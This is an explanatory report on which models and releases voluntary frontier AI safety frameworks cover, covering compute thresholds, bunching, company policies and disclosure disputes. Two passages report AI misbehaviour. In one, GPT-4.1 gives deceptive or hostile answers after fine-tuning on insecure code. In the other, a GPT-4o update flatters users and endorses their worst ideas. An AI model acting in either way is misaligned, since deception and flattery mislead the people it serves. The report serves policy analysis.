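# Which models, developers and releases voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks cover

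## What a coverage boundary is and how it changes behaviour

A voluntary frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published set of promises about how it will test and control its most advanced AI models where no law requires it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling such models before and during deployment. "Frontier" models are among the most capable of their time, but each framework defines the term differently. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. Most focus on a few severe dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI systems.

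The core mechanism is a capability threshold: a company names in advance a capability that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises tighter security and stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

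A single company often writes its own framework, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework. Companies can also make joint commitments. Sixteen agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to each publish a framework, and four more joined later. Governments write frameworks too. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) offered a menu of nine practices, from capability testing to controls on training data, for what it called a very small number of organisations. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

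### Four questions

A framework's coverage boundary is the set of tests in its text that determine what the framework applies to. A model that meets these tests is a covered model. The answers to four questions determine where the boundary lies.

In 2023, the UK government defined the models to be covered as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Many rules instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model is covered, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or 10^26 in a since-rescinded Biden-era US executive order. A third method is to use a test score. McDermott's *New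 executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a June 2026 order under which three US agencies set the boundary with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.

Coverage can depend on the developer. California's Senate Bill 53, a binding law, requires only a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework, so a small firm with an equally capable model does not have to. To be covered by a voluntary framework, a developer must also have chosen to join it.

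A framework's coverage can depend on a model's stage of development and how it is released. OpenAI's framework distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whatever the company's release plans. The difference matters for internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model in its own work or tests. Release takes two main forms. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and gives access only through its own service or partners. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the American framework would leave out open-weight models.

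One question is which later versions of a model a framework covers, since a model may change substantially within months of passing its tests. The UK government suggested a new risk assessment after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose) or when a model gains access to tools or plugins.

The answers are often hard to find in a framework's text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it had followed its framework. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. When commitments are that vague, the developer in effect decides case by case what its framework covers.

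### Three ways to fall outside

Suppose a framework covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the people who wrote it would certainly have wanted to test a model called Larch, but Larch falls below this threshold. The reason matters, and there are at least three possibilities.

In one case, Larch's developer found a more efficient training method and needed only 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP to match the previous year's covered models. Nobody was thinking about the framework. This is a coverage gap, a risk left outside the boundary without anyone acting to put it there.

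In another case, the developer planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, then split it. The parent company did the first 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and called the result a finished model. A subsidiary did the remaining 0.3 × 10^26 and called it a new project. The final model is the one the developer planned from the start. This is arbitrage, which means changing the form, place or label of an activity so that it falls outside a rule while its substance stays the same. Writers on bank regulation treat the flow of business across such boundaries as part of a wider "boundary problem".

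In the last case, the planned total was 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, including 0.04 × 10^26 for training Larch to refuse dangerous requests. The developer dropped that stage and finished at 0.98 × 10^26. Here the substance did change, for the worse, because the developer wanted to stay below the boundary. When a boundary rewards a choice that raises the risk the framework is meant to lower, it creates a perverse incentive.

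The fixes also differ. A lower threshold or a different measure would close the gap. Counting related training runs together would catch training split across several runs. In the last case, leaving safety training out of the count would be enough.

### Why draw a line at all

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report defends thresholds on the grounds that duties should be proportionate, with heavy ones falling on the few developers whose models warrant them and not on start-ups that lack the staff to comply. American labour law similarly exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. The report concedes that any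 exact line looks arbitrary, since a model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP is for practical purposes as dangerous as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26.

The drawback is that a threshold has to be based on something measurable. Drafters want it to capture danger, which nobody can measure, so they compromise between what they care about and what they can measure. Bommasani and colleagues sort the measurable things into four kinds.

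| Kind of threshold | Example | When a developer can know its side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models, such as DeepSeek; catches big firms that are only trying AI out |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training | Weak guide to risk; goes stale as training methods improve |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Unclear which tests deserve trust |
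| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer may not know the figure, especially for open-weight models |

Their default advice is to pick the kind that matches the purpose, such as a test of hacking skill if the worry is hacking, or a count of users if the worry is how many people depend on the model. Timing complicates this, because a duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the duty applied. It can also be hard to check whether a developer is in scope. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let each firm decide this for itself. Widespread "null compliance" followed, with firms disclosing nothing. The same could happen with voluntary frameworks, where the developer usually judges its own coverage.

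Developers can estimate training compute before they begin training, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to verify it. But the figure doesn't indicate how widely a model will spread, and it leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers, which is a growing share of the total. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, makes compute even harder to count. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should never be used alone and works best as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Commenters on their draft disagreed about whether to keep such thresholds, but all acknowledged that the flaws are serious.

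### The cost of being just above the line

A threshold also gives developers planning models slightly above it a reason to make them smaller. In an invented example, a framework covers every model trained with more than 100 units of compute, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. Each covered model costs its developer $10 million in tests and security, regardless of its size. Each developer has a planned size, which it would choose if the framework did not exist, and a smaller model earns it less. A small cut loses little, because the last few units of compute add little profit, but the loss grows quickly with larger cuts. Cutting a model to exactly 100 units loses 0.1 × (planned size − 100)² million dollars.

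| Planned size | Loss from shrinking to 100 | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | $1.6 million | $10 million | Shrink |
| 108 | $6.4 million | $10 million | Shrink |
| 110 | $10 million | $10 million | Either |
| 115 | $22.5 million | $10 million | Comply |

Developers that planned models between 100 and 110 units gain by shrinking them to 100, while those that planned larger models pay to comply. Models therefore cluster at 100, leaving a gap just above it. Economists call an unusual number of firms or products just below a threshold "bunching" and take it as evidence that they respond to the threshold. Quadrupling the cost of the framework to $40 million only doubles the gap, moving the break-even point from 110 units to 120. The effect on safety is mixed, since a model cut from 108 units to 100 is probably a little less capable but now goes untested.

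French labour law is the best-known real case. At 50 employees a firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a bulge of French firms just under 50 employees and a sharp drop between 49 and 50. The United States has no such bulge. Their model follows the same logic as the table. Managers of middling ability keep their firms at 49, while abler ones accept the cost and grow. The model also includes a cost that rises with every worker, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, which turned out to matter more than the fixed cost. This per-worker cost also makes firms well above 50 employees smaller. If the burden of testing grows with AI model size, the invented example understates how far a framework's influence reaches.

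Later research complicates the French evidence. The bulge just below 50 employees appears in tax returns, where employers report their own headcount. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt firm sizes from social security records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms had passed 50 employees but declared fewer, at little risk of a penalty. This looks like the better measurement, and it means that bunching can reflect under-reporting rather than firms staying small. A cluster of AI models just under a compute threshold could also reflect under-reporting if the figures come from the developers themselves. There are also far fewer frontier models than French firms, so a cluster could be due to chance even if the figures were accurate.

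### Members can leave

Developers can decline or quit a voluntary framework, unlike French firms, which are bound by French labour law. Suppose that quitting the invented framework would cost a developer $6 million in damaged reputation and lost customers. The developer that planned 104 units still shrinks its model, at a cost of $1.6 million. The developer at 108 quits, because shrinking would cost it $6.4 million. The developer at 115 would have paid the $10 million under a law, but it also quits because that is cheaper. As a result, none of the three complies. Except for developers that would do the work out of conviction, a voluntary framework cannot cost a member more than the member would lose by leaving.

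Covering more models makes a voluntary framework more expensive for developers, which can reduce the number of members. In a hypothetical example, twenty developers differ in how much they value membership, and the cost is still $10 million per covered model.

| Models covered per member | Cost per member | Developers that join | Models covered in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 16 | 16 |
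| 2 | $20 million | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | $30 million | 4 | 12 |

When the requirement rises from one model per member to two, six members leave, but the number of covered models still rises from 16 to 20. Raising it to three reduces coverage by eight models. These totals treat all models alike, but if the six members that left include the most careless developer, covering 20 models may be worse than covering 16.

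Potoski and Prakash (2013) argue in *Green Clubs* that stricter standards in voluntary environmental programmes produce more public benefit per member but may attract fewer members, and that a programme's overall effect depends on how it balances the two. A larger membership also makes a programme's reputation more widely known, but membership does little to identify the leaders if every firm belongs.

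In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash (2008) describe two voluntary programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and conclude that such programmes can have high growth or high standards, but not both. A company could join the 33/50 programme of 1991 with a short letter promising to cut its releases of any one of seventeen toxic chemicals by any amount. The agency invited about 8,000 companies, and about 1,300 participants signed up. Performance Track offered more benefits, including a low priority for routine inspections, but had stricter entry requirements, and after nearly eight years it had about 500 members.

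It is unclear whether 33/50's larger membership was a better result. An evaluation for the EPA found that the agency could not quantify up to 40% of the companies' pledges, and the agency never checked whether individual companies kept them. Releases of the chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, but 28% of the reduction credited to the programme came before it started. The two programmes differed in how much they required of members, not in how many products they covered, so they are relevant to AI coverage only where it affects the burden of joining.

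Treaty negotiators face the same choice between breadth and depth. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) gives the example of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators settled for a "pledge and review" structure with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The Seoul commitments on AI also achieved breadth, with twenty companies, but some of that breadth was nominal. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published, showed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

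## Company pledges and frameworks: which new models and versions must be assessed

A developer that joins a framework must decide whether the framework covers each finished model. Most models are revisions of an existing model, smaller and cheaper versions of it, or the same model with extra tools. The wording that separates new models from revisions determines how much testing the developer must do and how much of that testing outsiders can see.

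### Two shared pledges

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to publish a report on every significant public release. Nine more companies joined within about a year. Promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

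In the less demanding Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

Suppose a leading developer releases Model A, the most advanced model so far, in March. In June, another developer finishes Model B, which scores the same as A on every test. The Seoul promises apply to B because it matches the most advanced model, but the White House promises do not, because B is no more powerful than A.

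The White House wording makes some sense if the worry is about unknown abilities, because red-teaming model A has already shown roughly what a model of that strength can do. But red-teaming A doesn't show whether model B will refuse to help a poisoner. That depends on B's own training and the filters its developer builds around it, and a developer that trails the leaders and has a small safety team may well have weaker safeguards.

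Under the same wording, if two companies have equally strong models ready, only the one that releases first has to produce a report. There is no sign that any company delayed a release for this reason, and the advantage of being first to market probably far outweighs the burden of a report. It is also unclear which frontier the White House text meant. The named examples suggest a fixed threshold at about the level of GPT-4, which small, cheap models had passed by 2025. The word "current" suggests a threshold that rises whenever a more capable model appears, which would cover very few models.

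The Seoul threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. If the follower delays Model B until September and the leader releases a far stronger Model C in August, B no longer matches the most advanced models. It then falls outside the Seoul definition, though its abilities haven't changed since June. Both pledges depend on how a model compares with others at the time, even though the harm it could do depends on its own abilities.

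### What triggers an assessment

Capability thresholds deal with part of this problem, because the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon is just as dangerous after a stronger model comes out. But finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold requires testing it, so a framework still needs a rule about when to test.

Early frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to test models. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for more efficient training methods. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

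Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It kept the fourfold compute trigger in that revision but has since dropped it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a new text. OpenAI still applied the April 2025 version on 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, which describes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy that was still called the Frontier AI Framework when METR compared twelve companies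 in December 2025. Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 in that comparison.

| Company and version | What triggers an assessment | Revised or smaller versions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months since the last report, or release of a "significantly more capable" model | Go into the next periodic report, where Anthropic may group similar models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
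| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Any deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | First external deployment of a new frontier model | Covered if they bring meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Internal governance bodies |
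| Meta, 2 (after December 2025) | Release of a model trained from scratch, or of an update with much more compute or materially greater dangerous capabilities | Minor changes inherit the original's risk rating | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |

Anthropic now assesses models mainly on a schedule. Its periodic risk reports cover every model it offers to the public, regardless of capability, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The reports therefore include small and distilled models that a test of novelty would miss, but coverage can be delayed. Suppose Anthropic sets a report's coverage date at 1 January, releases a modest new model on 2 January and publishes the report on 31 January. The next report is due by the end of July, so the new model could wait almost seven months to appear in one. A model that Anthropic launched and withdrew between two coverage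 dates might never appear.

The delay applies only to the analysis of overall risk. Test results come out sooner because Anthropic also publishes a system card with each release, which covers the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Meta promises a "preparedness report" for the release of a model trained from scratch, an update that used substantially more compute, or an update that materially raises capabilities in the areas its framework tracks. Adding tools or a new type of input, such as images or speech, can count as such an update. Moving a model from closed access to open release calls for a revised report. The promise leaves Meta some discretion, since it will publish "in a timely manner" and "as appropriate".

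Meta gives a model with smaller changes the same risk rating as the model it started from, and requires at least equivalent safeguards. This default is sensible for a customer-service version of a chatbot, but odder for a change that makes the model more dangerous. Meta explicitly applies it to "non-material" modifications that increase capabilities in the tracked areas. The rule therefore depends on what Meta considers material, and Meta gives no numerical threshold.

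When models improve in small steps, whether a new one must be assessed can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a company must assess any model that is at least 30% better than some earlier one, and its successive releases score 100, 112, 125 and 140. Each is only about 12% better than the one before, so if the company compares each model with the previous release, it never has to assess any after the first. If it compares each with the last model it assessed, it must assess the fourth, which scores 40% above the first. Meta's compute test uses the last version with a published report as the baseline, and Anthropic's capability test uses all the models whose risks the company has publicly analysed. Both tests therefore add small steps together, although neither company defines how large the total has to be.

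OpenAI's framework bases coverage on danger rather than on whether a model is new. Its examples of covered deployments include every frontier model planned for release, changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, and incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A company can only discover an unexpected increase by testing for it, so the last example implies some routine testing of every version, though the framework does not specify how much.

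Since then OpenAI has moved towards earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. If OpenAI writes these practices into the new framework, a planned release will no longer be the main trigger for an assessment.

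Other companies vary in how precisely they specify when to test models, and some don't specify it at all. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a score of 50% on a public programming test as the threshold for starting full testing for dangerous capabilities. METR found rules on the timing or frequency of tests in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI. xAI's framework, dated August 2025, sets numerical limits on test results, such as how often a model may answer a forbidden question, but these limits have no effect until someone runs the tests. xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 and published the model card six weeks later.

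All of these companies judge their own models, and Anthropic has added the most checks on that judgement. Its staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess the substance of the company's decisions, so a debatable finding that a model was not "significantly more capable" would probably pass.

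### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. The model fixed 55% of the real software faults in a standard programming test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. It could also take in about a million tokens of text at once, eight times as many as GPT-4o. When TechCrunch asked about the missing card, an OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one.

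Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary but were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the performance gains made a report more important.

OpenAI was probably right under the wording of the shared pledges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already ahead of GPT-4.1 on most measures, and OpenAI's own o1 was ahead of it in reasoning. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, which was stronger still, with a system card. So GPT-4.1 was not more powerful than the industry frontier, and it is hard to argue that it matched the frontier. It is a real example of Model B in September, an impressive model that other models had already overtaken.

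The weakness is that OpenAI used the label "not frontier" inconsistently. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, with a paper that at first described it as not a frontier model. OpenAI soon deleted that line, and it published a full system card for GPT-4.5 anyway. Within two months, it also called GPT-4.1 "not frontier" and released it without a system card. The next day, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed GPT-4.5 among the frontier releases whose test results the company had published.

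In that announcement, the company promised to publish findings "with each frontier model release". The Decoder reported this as a plan to publish with each new model launch, which is how most readers would have understood it. But the word "frontier" left out new models not classed as frontier models, such as GPT-4.1.

Within ten days, Owain Evans, who studies AI safety at Oxford, reported that when his team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, it gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions substantially more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. This is weak evidence that a system card would have helped, because the fault appeared only after unusual training and OpenAI's standard tests would probably have missed it. But it does show that a model behind the frontier can behave worse than its predecessor in ways that nobody predicted from its rank.

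OpenAI made a partial concession on 14 May 2025, the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, by opening a public web page of safety test results that included the model. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems team, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety questions were different from those of a frontier model. The page covered harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards, and false statements, but not the tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Later in 2025, OpenAI began to publish short addenda to existing system cards for revised models such as GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1. An addendum takes much less work than a full card and avoids the argument about whether the revision is a frontier model.

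### Gemini 2.5 Pro: "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model yet. The model immediately topped a popular leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. It qualified under both pledges, and Google could not have used OpenAI's defence. But Google released it as "experimental" and published no model card (Google's term for a system card).

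Tulsee Doshi, who headed product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the full launch. She said Google would publish the model card when the model became generally available, and that it had already done safety testing and red-teaming.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
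|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental release, at first mainly to paying subscribers | 0 |
| By 30 March | Free users get access | 5 |
| 16 April | Short model card with little on dangerous capabilities | 22 |
| 28 April | Longer document with detailed test results | 34 |
| 17 June | General availability | 84 |

The release was "limited" for less than a week. Google published safety results after several weeks of criticism, well before general availability. If it had kept to its stated plan, anyone with a Google account could have used the model for twelve weeks before any were published.

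Critics were unhappy with the card as well as the delay. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the first version sparse, and it did not mention Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The missing details mattered more than usual because, according to Google's technical report of June 2025, the model had passed an "alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, an early warning set below the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

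In an open letter on 29 August 2025, sixty members of the UK Parliament from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The signatories asked the company to define "deployment" as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was meeting its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had been through rigorous safety checks, including checks by outside testers.

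The accusation is hard to settle from the text of the pledges. At Seoul the companies promised to assess frontier models before deploying them, and Google says it did. They also promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, but set no deadline for any particular model. The complaint fits the White House pledge better, because that pledge required a report on each significant public release, though it set no deadline either. Google probably met the literal terms of both pledges, but for a month it withheld the evidence others needed to check.

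By November 2025 Google's practice had changed. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview", but published the model card the same day and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework that month. The publication requirements in California's Senate Bill 53 were due to take effect six weeks later, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to the critics.

An experimental release to a few thousand users can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, and a developer that had to finish all its paperwork first might skip the trial. But labelling a release experimental does not limit how many people use the model. Meta has since defined a "controlled deployment" as one that reaches only a limited percentage of a product's users. Meta promises a preliminary assessment before such a deployment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in the dangerous areas than earlier ones,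 and it publishes the findings with the later, wider release.

That is better than a label, because it puts some testing before any public use. But Meta does not state the percentage. Its apps reach more than three billion people a day, so a trial on 1% of them could involve over 30 million people. A fixed number of users would be a better limit than a percentage.

### Does every minor version need an assessment?

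There are strong practical reasons not to assess every new model and version. A serious test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons can require specialists, weeks of work and a comparison group of people without the model. Anthropic found that its three-month schedule led teams to run tests often instead of improving them. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that more frequent deployments needed evaluations that could scale.

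At a hypothetical company, the safety team can do 48 weeks of assessments a year, and a full assessment takes 12 weeks. The company releases two new models and ten minor versions in a year. Fully assessing all twelve would take 144 weeks, three times what the team can manage, so it would have to rush the assessments or delay releases. Fully assessing the two new models and spending a week checking each minor version would take 34 weeks.

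Meta's framework already contains a check of this kind for cyberattacks. Meta first gives a model simple hacking exercises, each against a single target with few defences, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and stops there. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk and does not deploy it until harder tests, on realistic networks and large bodies of code, are complete. A model that reaches the threshold therefore needs the harder tests even if Meta calls it an update.

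Automated tests make it practical to check every version of a model, but they also make it easier to drop the slow work with human experts. The same week that OpenAI released GPT-4.1, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Heidecke credited automation with striking "a good balance". Outsiders cannot tell whether automation has extended testing or replaced expert work unless the company publishes which tests it ran.

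The practical defence justifies testing minor versions less, but not keeping the results private. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, so delaying publication did not reduce the testing it had to do. OpenAI had safety results for GPT-4.1, which it put on a web page a month after the release. In both cases, the label spared the company the work of writing up its tests and the discomfort of having others read them.

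A GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that calling an update minor can be a poor guide to whether it will cause problems. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their worst ideas. The update was not a new frontier model and had no dangerous new capability. OpenAI's usual tests did not measure flattery, and the company overruled some expert testers who felt that something was off. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Severe-risk frameworks do not cover flattery, so this was not strictly a failure of coverage, but it is evidence against assuming that a modest revision will behave like the model it came from.

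The objection to self-labelling is therefore stronger than the defence, but only on disclosure. A reasonable rule would require developers to run a quick check on every version, do a full assessment when the check's results or a large change warrant one, and publish the check's results on the day of release. Developers would still apply the label themselves, but anyone could compare it with the results.

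### When a rival releases first

Under several frameworks, what a company must do after an assessment finds danger can depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and reported that safety experts were split over the revised framework as a whole.

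To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful company. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's are at 8 when a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4, and so could every other careful company with the same clause. Attackers would then have several poorly protected models to choose from instead of one, and the others would still be available if the rival later fixed or withdrew its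 model. OpenAI decides whether that counts as a meaningful increase in overall risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed for lower safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic made this exception the basis of the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of other developers, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to do alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

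Anthropic's remaining promise to delay development applies in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or has doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a very high bar.

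The most likely case seems to fall between these two. For example, Anthropic and two rivals might all reach that level within a few months, with one of the rivals being careless. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from its promise to delay, so neither promise would apply. The policy would still allow Anthropic to pause, and Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but it does not commit to it.

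Anthropic does make the exception harder to use. If a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The report must also explain what Anthropic knows about its competitors' safeguards and how that affected the decision. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, but Anthropic's rule also requires the reasoning, which gives critics more to examine.

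A rival's release can also loosen a framework through the framework's definitions, without any special clause. Meta's first framework, as quoted by METR, set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable anything that a competitor's model already makes possible, so each dangerous release by another developer would have made Meta's models look safer. The second version mostly drops this test, keeping "uniquely" in only one part of its definition of critical risk. A model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, and for most cyberattacks Meta measures that contribution against a world without frontier AI.

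Other companies compare their models against a baseline from a fixed year. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Under either rule, a competitor's release can change what the company must do about a dangerous model, but not whether the model counts as dangerous.

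## The 10^26 compute threshold and the Claude models trained below it

Company frameworks leave a lot to judgement, such as whether an update is "material" or a new model "significantly more capable". A compute threshold replaces that judgement with a number that a developer can work out before training starts. The best-known threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which several American rules have used. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than that.

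### Why compute, and how to estimate it

The argument for using compute rests on a pattern that OpenAI researchers reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured how well language models of many sizes predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in text the models had not seen before. The models' error, called the loss, fell smoothly as training compute rose. A tenfold increase in compute, split sensibly between a larger model and more text, cut the loss by about 11%. Models with a lower loss were usually better at other tasks too, so drafters could use compute as a measurable predictor of general ability. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the paper, later co-founded Anthropic and explained in December 2026 why compute had become a poor guide.

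The same paper contains the usual rule of thumb for a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to correct the error takes about four more per parameter.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
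|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| An invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion (of 671 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Llama's training compute is below the 10^26 threshold, and the invented model's is above it. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama but uses only a small part of its network for each token, so its training compute is less than a tenth of Llama's.

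Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run, so 25,000 of them would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations.

### Where the two numbers came from

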